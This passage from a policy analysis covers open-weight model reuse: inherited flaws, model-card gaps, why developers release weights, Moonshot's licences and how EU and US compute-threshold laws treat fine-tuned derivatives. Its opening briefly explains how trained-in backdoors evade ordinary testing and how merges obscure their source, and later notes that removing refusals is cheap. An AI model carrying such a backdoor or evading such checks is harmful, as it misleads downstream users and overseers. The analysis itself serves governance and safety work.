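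Hidden behaviour is even harder to find. Someone who trains a model can add a backdoor, which makes the model behave differently only when a particular signal appears in its input. Ordinary tests won't find the backdoor unless they happen to include that signal. Casper and colleagues consider open-weight models more exposed to backdoors than closed ones because they often pass through many hands, and anyone along the way could add one.

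Most inherited flaws are probably accidental, such as a bias or a vulnerability to certain misleading prompts. When many products are built on a few donor models, they can all fail in the same way at once. A company that hosts its model can correct it for every customer in a day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that this helps only those who adopt it.

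Adopting a corrected checkpoint may be expensive. A company that has done its own RL on the faulty checkpoint has to repeat that training on the corrected one or try to transfer its changes by weight arithmetic, which should work best when the correction is small. A company that has added as much training as Cursor could have to choose between keeping the flaw and spending millions of dollars.

### What model cards record

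To act on a warning about a donor, people need to know which models came from it. They usually look in the model card, the documentation page published with a model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

| What the model has | Models out of 500 |
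|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 |
| An explicit licence | 425 |
| Safety-specific information | 376 |
| A policy on acceptable uses | 106 |

The safety figure overstates how much the cards disclose, because many say only that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how it was tested or when its safeguards fail. Popular models were no better documented than others. Documentation depended more on the developer. Meta's and Google's cards often mentioned safety topics, while Alibaba's Qwen cards did so much less. Qwen models made up 19 per cent of the sample, so gaps in their cards affect many derivatives.

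Written limits on use can also get lost. About 61 per cent of the models had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let people use and modify a model for any purpose. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences don't mention it, so a downstream developer could follow every term that came with the download without learning that the policy exists.

Model cards are weakest on where a model's behaviour came from. Chae and colleagues call this the "hidden heritage" problem. Developers rarely disclose in a standard form whether they trained a model on another model's answers or used another model as a judge, so readers can't tell which earlier model shaped its refusals or opinions. According to Casper and colleagues, cards also often omit how much pretraining data the developer filtered out, which leaves little information for someone who wants a checkpoint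 that never learned certain material.

Flaws are harder to trace when developers rename or merge models. If a developer renames a model without naming its parent, comparing weights can often still identify the base. But if someone merges five specialists made from the same base and the result has a backdoor, the comparison may not show which specialist introduced it.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list a model's ancestors, including any whose outputs it was trained on, along with the origin of its safety training and the results of specific tests. The card would help honest developers warn one another, but it would depend on each developer in the chain filling it in, and developers could leave out a parent model they wanted to hide.

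## Who pays for the models that others reuse, and will they keep releasing them?

A company that builds on a released checkpoint inherits its abilities and flaws without paying to train it. Zbeeb and colleagues, who transferred the effects of reinforcement learning between models by arithmetic, call the donor's cost "externalized". Economists usually use that word for a harm imposed on others without their consent, such as a factory polluting a river that people fish in. But Moonshot chose to train Kimi K2.5 and publish it, and Cursor's use of the weights didn't add to Moonshot's training bill. An economist would call the release a positive externality, meaning a benefit to others that the developer doesn't fully charge for.

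Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Suppose that releasing a model would cost its developer $60 million in lost sales, bring in $40 million of new business and be worth $300 million to everyone else. The release would leave the world $280 million better off, but the developer would lose $20 million, so it keeps the weights to itself. The developer has already paid for training, so that cost doesn't affect this choice, though it does affect whether the developer can afford to train another model.

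Releasing a model can also have costs that the developer doesn't pay, such as damage by criminals who use the weights. If that damage came to $400 million in the example, the world would be better off without the release. But the developer would still publish if it expected $70 million of new business instead of $40 million. Developers may therefore release too few harmless models and too many dangerous ones.

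### Why developers release anyway

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at around $200 million. A company can justify giving such a model away if it sells something people need to use it. Alibaba rents out computing power, and its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said open models benefit the company by raising demand for training and running models. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this growth to developers who build on Alibaba's Qwen models, though the general boom in AI would have raised demand for cloud computing anyway. Nvidia has a similar reason to publish its Nemotron models, since most people who download a large model need Nvidia's chips to run it.

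Tsai also said that companies with only a model to sell struggle to make money from open source. For them, releasing a model is mainly advertising. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds. Its product director, Li Zixuan, said in an interview that a company can become famous through an open model and then earn money from its paid service: "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes the interview and adds that Li saw openness as the only way into the American market, where customers don't trust a Chinese company's hosted service.

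Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, changed his position in a similar way. In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were closed, he said that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational and that only laggards might do it. In August 2025, after releasing Kimi K2, he described open weights as partly a belief and partly a way to find customers. He gave the example of a start-up that trains a legal agent on K2. A year later, Harvey trained a legal agent on K3.

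Developers may also hope that outsiders will improve their models. Kotasthane and colleagues cite the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who compares Chinese AI companies to a study group whose members build on each other's releases. But Yang said that releasing K2 did not help Moonshot improve the base model. Both can be right, because rival laboratories can learn from each other's releases even if ordinary users give little back. Cursor, for instance, published a report on how it trained Composer 2 but did not release the weights, so Moonshot can copy the methods but can't build on the model.

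Reputation is another reason to release models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earns respect. Respect among researchers presumably makes it easier to hire them.

Cheung and Wang think Chinese companies release weights partly because American export controls leave them too few chips to serve many users themselves. They report that Liang told investors China has only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Kotasthane and colleagues disagree. If a chip shortage were the main reason, the companies with the fewest chips would release the most models. But Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud business, releases the most, while several smaller companies first tried to keep their models closed. This is good evidence that a chip shortage isn't necessary for release, but a shortage could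 still have made the decision easier for a company like Moonshot.

The Chinese state has its own reasons to encourage release. Government offices, banks and the military can run an open-weight model offline, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a leading model once its weights are public. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* describes a slower benefit, in which cheap models spread through factories and logistics networks and produce data for training better ones. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

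### Subsidy, free-riding and dependence

Three claims about open release can each be true without the others: that donors subsidise their followers, that followers free-ride on donors, and that release is a strategy to make others dependent. People arguing about open release often treat them as a single claim.

"Subsidy" describes what followers gain from an open release better than what the developer loses. If Moonshot's K2.5 cost $8.8 million to train, as Synopticon Research estimates, ten companies that each needed such a model would together avoid spending $88 million, while Moonshot would still have spent only $8.8 million. Moonshot loses money on a follower only if that follower would otherwise have paid for Moonshot's service or takes customers away from it.

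The original developer's investors and paying customers cover most of the cost of training a released model, and in China taxpayers cover some of it. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Kotasthane and colleagues write that Chinese provinces offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50 per cent of the cloud computing costs of training a model.

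Free-riding means using something without helping to pay for it. Airbnb and DoorDash do this, since neither has paid a Chinese developer. Developers that release models can free-ride too. If the American accusations of distillation are correct, Moonshot saved money on post-training at the expense of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Cursor is a less clear case. When users discovered that Composer 2 was built on K2.5, Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, and said that Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". According to the post, Moonshot supplied the model, Fireworks AI hosted it for RL and for serving users, and Cursor trained it further and sold the result. Moonshot was presumably paid by one of the other two, but the companies have not published the terms. Moonshot got no publicity at first because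 Cursor's launch announcement left out the model's origin.

The US House's Homeland Security and China committees make the fullest case that China's open releases are intended to create dependence. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses while they offer prices that American companies struggle to match. The committees argue that these developers are now starting to make money from the dependence through stricter licences and paid agreements.

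The committees' main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, similarly says that China is using state policy and capital to kill competition, because it is weaker in the most advanced models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

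Others see ordinary competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compares Chinese models to Chinese cars and consumer electronics, which also won customers with good performance at a much lower price. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), he puts the models at about 90 per cent of the capability of American ones for a fraction of the cost. Buyers give similar reasons. According to Reuters' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* (2026), Siemens chief executive Roland Busch sees "no disadvantages" in using Chinese open models for industrial automation, and mentions their cost and how easily Siemens can customise them.

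Most of the evidence for a state strategy concerns what officials and academics hope to gain from the releases, rather than why the companies began them. Kotasthane and colleagues found no sign that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and think Beijing saw the political value of open models only after R1 succeeded abroad. Li and Yang also give commercial explanations for the releases. Beijing can still use the releases to encourage dependence, even if companies began them for their own reasons.

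Using a released model does not necessarily make a company dependent on its developer. IANS points out that a company can keep using a downloaded model even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions. DoorDash told the committees it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, whereas Huawei's customers had to replace physical equipment. Dependence is more likely for a company that has invested heavily in one developer's model, as Cursor did, or that needs each new version to stay competitive. Renting Chinese cloud services along with the model would also increase dependence.

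### Moonshot's stricter licences

Moonshot's licences show how a developer without a large cloud business can try to recover more of its costs. Kimi K2's licence only required products with very large audiences or revenues to display the model's name, and K2.5's had a similar condition. Neither licence required these large users to pay.

The licence for K3 goes further (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Its new requirement applies to companies that run a "Model as a Service" business, which broadly means selling access to hosted models. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or anything derived from it commercially. The display clause had a threshold of $20 million a month for a single product. The new threshold is a twelfth of that and counts all revenue, so it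 would cover a large cloud company that earned nothing from K3.

Moonshot has most reason to worry about competition from hosting companies, which can sell access to K3 without having paid to train it, and so could undercut Moonshot and still make a profit. Soon after the release, seven providers offered K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Free competition would normally push prices down towards the cost of running the model. The matching prices may mean that the providers pay Moonshot a share, though they could also have copied its price list in the first days.

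The clause probably doesn't affect most other users. Harvey sells legal tools rather than hosted models, so it may not need an agreement, but its partner Fireworks AI probably does. A hospital that runs K3 on its own servers owes nothing. Moonshot therefore still gives the model away to most people who would build on it, and charges the users it can most easily collect from.

Moonshot can enforce its licence only against companies it can identify and sue. Composer 2's origin became public because an independent developer noticed it. A company that hides its use of K3, or operates where Moonshot can't easily enforce a contract, can ignore the terms. The licence therefore gives Moonshot some income from large, visible companies but doesn't stop K3's capabilities from spreading.

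### Who will release the next models?

Large developers have moved in both directions, and several have changed course within two years.

| Developer | What it does with its strongest models |
|---|---|
| Meta | Published them until it turned to closed development in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Keeps them closed, but released the smaller gpt-oss models in August 2025 |
| ByteDance | Keeps its Doubao models closed |
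| Alibaba | Kept Qwen 3 Max closed, but promised in July 2026 to publish Qwen3.8 |
| Z.ai | Kept its flagship closed in 2024 and began publishing after R1 |
| Moonshot AI | Kept its models closed in early 2024, now publishes them on stricter terms |

Yang's remark about laggards fits part of this pattern. OpenAI has some of the best models but openly releases only weaker ones. Moonshot's K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index when it was released, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). A Chinese company that overtook both would have more to lose by releasing its models openly. But Meta turned away from open release without having the best model, so falling behind doesn't guarantee openness.

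Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish everything, while management cared more about revenue from paid access. Alibaba's promise to publish Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, suggests that the technical team's view still has influence.

Developers that succeed by building on open models may later train their own and not release them. Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times the total for Composer 2.5, which the earlier estimate put at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new model will take about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre has the equivalent of a million H100 chips, which could do that much computation in about 19 days at 25 per cent of their peak speed. The two companies have not promised to release the weights, so the best-known product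 built on an open-weight model may end up helping to pay for another closed model.

In the United States, Nvidia has made the largest commitment to open models. According to the investor Tunguz, it plans to spend $26 billion over five years, or $5.2 billion a year. That is more than the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on training in 2025, although Nvidia's figure covers a whole programme of work. Despite this planned spending, American open models have so far trailed Chinese ones. Tunguz calculated in March 2026 that the leading American open models were eight months old on average, compared with seven weeks for Chinese ones. In November the House committees found that the best American open-weight model ranked behind six Chinese ones.

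American start-ups that develop open-weight models have trouble raising money. *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes Mark McQuade, who runs one of them, Arcee AI, as saying that "every tier-one VC pretty much said no". The economics of public goods would predict this, because a venture investor needs the company itself to earn the return, and Arcee has no chips or data centres to sell alongside its model.

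Downstream companies have a strong interest in the supply of open models, but they have mostly defended it through political appeals such as letters, which cost far less than a share of the next training run. The Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, wrote to the White House in the summer of 2026 to oppose restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta sent letters against early regulation of open models, according to Science and Technology Daily's *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026).

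The Chinese government could also cut the supply of open models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and July 2026. The talks covered open and closed models, and two people familiar with the discussions said any limits might apply only to future models. At a meeting of legal experts in May, one speaker proposed letting companies publish basic models after a simple filing, reviewing frontier models for security, and generally keeping the most sensitive models unpublished.

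The draft rules that followed on 16 October are milder. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports simpler licensing for open-source releases and no controls on technology that is already public. According to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, the list would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, models with more than 2 trillion parameters and models among the ten most capable in the world. K3 and Qwen3.8 both exceed the parameter limit, but open-source releases would get a licence automatically. The account also said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed registration.

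The public consultation closed on 15 November. If the final rules match this description, Chinese companies can keep publishing their best models for now. But the government would have a register of releases and a licensing system that it could tighten later, for example by ending the automatic licences for the largest models.

Kotasthane and colleagues expect China to begin gradually restricting open releases around late 2028. By then, they think, a few large companies will dominate the Chinese market, foreign developers will rely more on Chinese cloud services, and further releases will do little more to lower American companies' prices. If China cut off releases earlier, foreign users would switch to other providers' open models and Alibaba would lose cloud customers. The date is a guess, but the reasoning explains why Beijing might hesitate to use its power to restrict releases. China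 never restricted exports of solar panels, for much the same reason.

### What a halt would change

If every developer stopped publishing tomorrow, existing checkpoints would still be available. Attackers could keep using GLM-5.3, and Harvey could keep training K3. Downstream developers could also keep improving old models the way Z.ai improved GLM-5.2, whose ability to develop exploits it more than doubled in two months without changing the base model. Distillation would continue too, but without new open-weight teachers, developers would have to buy answers from closed models.

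However, the lag between open and closed models would grow by up to a month every month, depending on how much downstream developers gained through further training. The checkpoints' knowledge would also go out of date, so a programming assistant pretrained in 2026 wouldn't know about software libraries written in 2028. Continued pretraining can add such knowledge, and training on a trillion new tokens would take only about 6 per cent of the compute used to pretrain K2. It is less clear how long developers could keep up by adding RL to an old base model, since Cursor's small experiment suggested that RL achieves more on a better one.

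Eventually someone else would train a replacement. If the cost of matching a $200 million model halved every year, it would fall to $50 million after two years, which more companies, governments and charities could afford. Kotasthane and colleagues call the wait for a replacement the "compensation delay". They think a delay of a few months would make little difference, but one of 12 to 18 months would give China real bargaining power over countries that had built on its models.

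Open releases would end only if every capable developer stopped publishing models. Anyone can download a released model, so one company that keeps publishing can supply everyone. If only the Chinese companies stopped, users would fall back on the best openly released American model. That model ranked tenth in November, but its rank doesn't show how much capability users would lose.

Developers seem more likely to delay open releases than to stop them. Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers might offer a new model only as a paid service for six months before publishing the weights. Added to the four- to seven-month lag that AISI measured in cybersecurity, this would put open-weight models 10 to 13 months behind. Defenders would have more time to fix weaknesses, and developers could watch for misuse while they still controlled access. Downstream companies would have to wait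 six months longer for each new model to build on, or pay for early access.

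## How do laws based on training compute count the compute a developer inherits?

Several laws place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. Legislators chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts and more compute has usually meant a more capable model. A threshold is simple to apply when one company does all the training, but when a second company continues the training, somebody has to decide whether the first company's compute counts toward the second company's total.

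Suppose a law's duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. One company uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to further train an open-weight model that had already taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the law counts only the compute each developer adds, neither reaches the threshold, although the finished model took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Another company takes a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses 10²⁰ more to teach it the company's house style. If the law counts the total, this company takes on the same duties as the original developer because of a change that cost a few hundred dollars.

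### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. The lower level generally covers models that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider (the company legally responsible for the model) must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The higher level covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its provider must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

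The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. A modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of a significant change is that

added compute > inherited compute ÷ 3

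This is the same as an inherited share below 75 per cent. A light fine-tune, with an inherited share of over 99 per cent, is far from meeting this condition, while Cursor's Composer 2, at about 25 per cent, easily meets it.

The one-third figure is only an indicator, and the European Commission can still judge each case on its facts. But on its Q&A page, the Commission treats the figure as the test and tells developers that most fine-tuning won't make them providers. A company that makes a dangerous change using little compute could reasonably cite that page to argue that it isn't a provider.

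The Commission compares added compute with the donor's compute rather than a fixed amount because training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed limit, a company might take on duties for training a large model on certain documents, while a competitor could train a small model on the same documents without taking on any. The drawback is that developers can add more compute to a larger donor without taking on duties. Cursor added roughly 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to Kimi K2.5, about three times the compute used to train K2.5. If K2.5 had taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the same addition would have been less than a third of that, and Cursor would probably not have become a provider.

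If a modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the donor and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold: 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the donor has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't.

Harvey's legal model Tenet shows how much the limit can depend on whether a developer can estimate the original model's compute. Harvey and Fireworks AI added very roughly 0.9 to 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP to Kimi K3. If K3 took at least as much compute as K2, the limit is a third of K3's compute, or at least 10²⁴ FLOP, and the addition is well under it. But if Harvey couldn't estimate K3's compute and K3 had no systemic-risk status, the limit would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the addition would be about three to ten times the limit. Companies that build on a large model therefore benefit when its developer publishes the number of training tokens, which helps them estimate its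 compute.

A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. Cursor would have to describe its code data but not the trillions of tokens that Moonshot used. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. But if the original model has systemic risk and the modifier crosses the one-third threshold, the modifier takes on the full set of safety duties and must notify the Commission.

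The one-third test never applies to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that the final version treats everything a developer does after pretraining as part of the same model's lifecycle. When Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 through post-training alone, it therefore didn't create a new model under the guidelines, and its existing duties continue, even though GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable at developing exploits. Another company that made the same improvement with less than a third of the original compute would have none of a provider's duties, unless the Commission considered the change in capability instead of relying on the compute indicator.

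### What goes into the total

The Commission's guidelines define training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the Commission uses a broader cumulative total, which includes most of the compute that made the model more capable.

| Counts towards the cumulative total | Does not have to count |
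|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and RL | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded examples | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training of any existing weights built into the model | Training of a teacher model used for distillation |
| | Training of a separate reward model |
| | Experiments that only taught the researchers something |

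If a developer generates 100 private examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. Every operation counts equally, however precise the arithmetic, so a developer can't lower its total by rounding numbers to fewer bits. Estimates may be off by up to 30 per cent.

Under the third line of the table, inherited compute counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, because a developer that starts from someone else's checkpoint has built existing weights into its model. The EU therefore compares added compute with inherited compute to decide who is responsible, but adds the two together to decide how risky the model is.

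One formula in the guidelines could mislead a developer that uses a model like Kimi K2. The Commission gives the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token and tells developers to count all the parameters, but it says the formula is for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. For K2, the formula would give almost 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly ten times the systemic-risk threshold. Counting only the parameters active for each token gives 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold.

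### Composer 2 as a test case

Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then trained it on about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. At six operations for each of the 32 billion active parameters, this comes to about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who builds on K2.5 then faces roughly these limits:

| Compute added to K2.5 | Likely position of the modifier |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Not a provider |
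| 2 to 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| More than 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Provider of a model presumed to have systemic risk |

Cursor's addition of about 1.8 × 10²⁵ puts Composer 2 in the last row, with a total of about 2.4 × 10²⁵. The result doesn't depend much on how one counts RL. If the whole addition was RL and one counted only the six operations per parameter used for learning, the addition would fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, still nearly twice the inherited compute. The total would then be about 1.7 × 10²⁵.

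This is an estimate based on Cursor's own account of its compute, not a legal finding, and Cursor could respond in several ways. It could say that a programming agent is too specialised to be a general-purpose model, although the Commission counts code as language. It could also accept that the model is over the threshold but argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models. That would be harder to argue because Composer 2 scored between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on Cursor's own benchmark. The safety duties would apply while the Commission considered the argument.

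Selling access to a model in the EU, or building it into an app sold there, counts as placing it on the market, so keeping the weights private doesn't exempt Cursor from the Act.

The Commission didn't expect a case like this so soon. Out-Law News reported on the 2025 draft of the guidelines and wrote that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, knew of no existing modification large enough to bring systemic-risk duties. Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, less than a year after the Commission consulted on that draft.

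The table also shows how much training stays unregulated. At the chip speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2 million to $11 million. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it imagined an attacker with at most several million dollars for chips. Such an attacker could improve K2.5 considerably and stay below the one-third threshold.

### Open licences and the EU's exemption

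Developers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to write the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and redistribute them without payment. The Commission accepts a requirement to credit the developer but rejects licences that require a separate commercial agreement or payment above a certain scale of use.

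Moonshot's licences for K2 and K2.5 probably allow the exemption, because their display clause resembles a requirement to give credit. Moonshot probably lost any exemption K3 would otherwise have had by requiring large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. A model with systemic risk can't use the exemption under any licence.

### Did the EU change its thresholds in 2026?

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the amendments apparently do not change how the Act counts inherited compute. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mostly postpones the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and policing. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no change to the compute thresholds or the one-third rule.

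The Commission can also raise the 10²⁵ threshold by itself. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pressed for a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed itself by April 2026, although dozens of models were about to pass the threshold.

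The Commission has also put off setting detailed criteria for using its power to designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, whatever its compute. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, found from an internal document that it had moved this work down its list for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes the same document and lists a review of the compute threshold among the remaining priorities.

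Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a company that disagreed with the one-third rule could challenge it there.

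### California, New York and the rescinded export rule

American lawmakers set their thresholds ten times higher than the EU's. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Chae and colleagues note. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Developers of these "frontier models" must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

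California's rule is hard to apply to downstream developers. It defines a frontier model by its total training compute, which must be above 10²⁶ operations, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet that definition. Suppose a company adds 6 × 10²⁵ operations to an open-weight model that took 6 × 10²⁵ to train. The total, 1.2 × 10²⁶, is above the threshold, but the company is a frontier developer only if the original run counts as compute it used. Counting the original run would also make a frontier developer of anyone who lightly fine-tuned a model above 10²⁶, provided the change was material.

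Composer 2 is below California's threshold of 10²⁶ on either reading, since its total is about 2.5 × 10²⁵. Composer 2.5 is also below it, at about 4 × 10²⁵. The same product could therefore be classified as having systemic risk under EU law and still fall below California's threshold. The larger model that Cursor is training from scratch with SpaceXAI would be above the threshold, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁶, but it inherits no weights from Moonshot.

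New York's legislature tried to cover distillation directly. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The June text therefore shows how a legislature might approach distillation, but it is weaker evidence of developers' current duties.

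The $5 million minimum would have protected students and small companies, but it would also have exempted most of the distillation described so far. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers probably cost a few thousand dollars. The June text also defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one, so Direct-OPD, which transfers the effect of RL from a small model to a larger one, would not have counted.

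The US Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule issued in January 2025, took the opposite approach and protected models built on open weights. It restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, however much compute they had taken, and closed models less advanced than the best open-weight model. It also made allowance for closed models that a company had made by adding a limited amount of training to open weights, because restricting a slightly modified copy achieves little when anyone abroad can download the original. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

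### Changes that the counts miss

The one-third rule works best when one company adds a lot of ordinary training to one donor model, as Cursor did. Other kinds of reuse are harder to count.

**A borrowed weight difference.** Suppose Cursor published the weights of Composer 2, and another developer subtracted K2.5's weights and added the difference to a close relative of K2.5. The arithmetic would take about three operations per weight, or 3 × 10¹² in all. If only this arithmetic counts as the modification, it is far below one third of the original compute. If Cursor's training counts too, the modification is about three times the original compute. The Commission includes the training of merged weights in the cumulative total, so the new model would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP. But it doesn't clearly apply the same principle to the one-third test, which decides whether anyone is responsible for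 that total.

**A merge.** Adding up the compute of merged models can also exaggerate the total. Imagine five specialists made from one base model that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each with another 10²³ of RL. The training behind the merged model comes to

4 × 10²⁴ + 5 × 10²³ = 4.5 × 10²⁴

A developer who added the five models' published totals would get 2.05 × 10²⁵ and conclude that the merged model had systemic risk. The guidelines don't explain how to count the compute of a shared ancestor. Counting each training run once would be sensible, but it requires knowing which models the specialists were built from, and most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

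DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by fine-tuning it on R1's answers, which probably took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain the Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens. The Commission's one-third threshold is therefore about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 800 times the compute DeepSeek added. Including the compute used to generate the answers would hardly change this, and the Commission doesn't count R1's own training. Yet the fine-tuning improved the model far more than DeepSeek's long RL run on the same base did.

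Leaving out the teacher's compute makes sense when a student trains on only a few thousand answers from a huge model, because the student learns only a small part of what the teacher can do. Counting all of the teacher's training compute would put many weak models over the threshold. But leaving it all out undercounts the compute inherited by students that learn a lot. The right figure would be somewhere in between, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate it.

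**A chain of small changes.** Suppose one company adds 30 per cent to a model that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a second company adds 30 per cent to the result:

6 × 10²⁴ × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁵

The final model is over the systemic-risk threshold, but neither company added a third, so neither becomes its provider under the indicator. After ten such steps, the model would have nearly 14 times its original compute. Long chains of heavy training are unlikely for now, because most developers start from a large organisation's model and few derivatives have many descendants. But a company could split its own training into stages or between subsidiaries, and the guidelines don't explain how to add these up. A regulator would presumably treat an obvious attempt at evasion as one modification.

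Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of its original training compute, but may change its systemic risk more than a year of harmless reinforcement learning would. The underlying legal test covers this because it is based on whether the risk changes significantly. The compute indicator will never detect such a small modification.

### Proposed repairs

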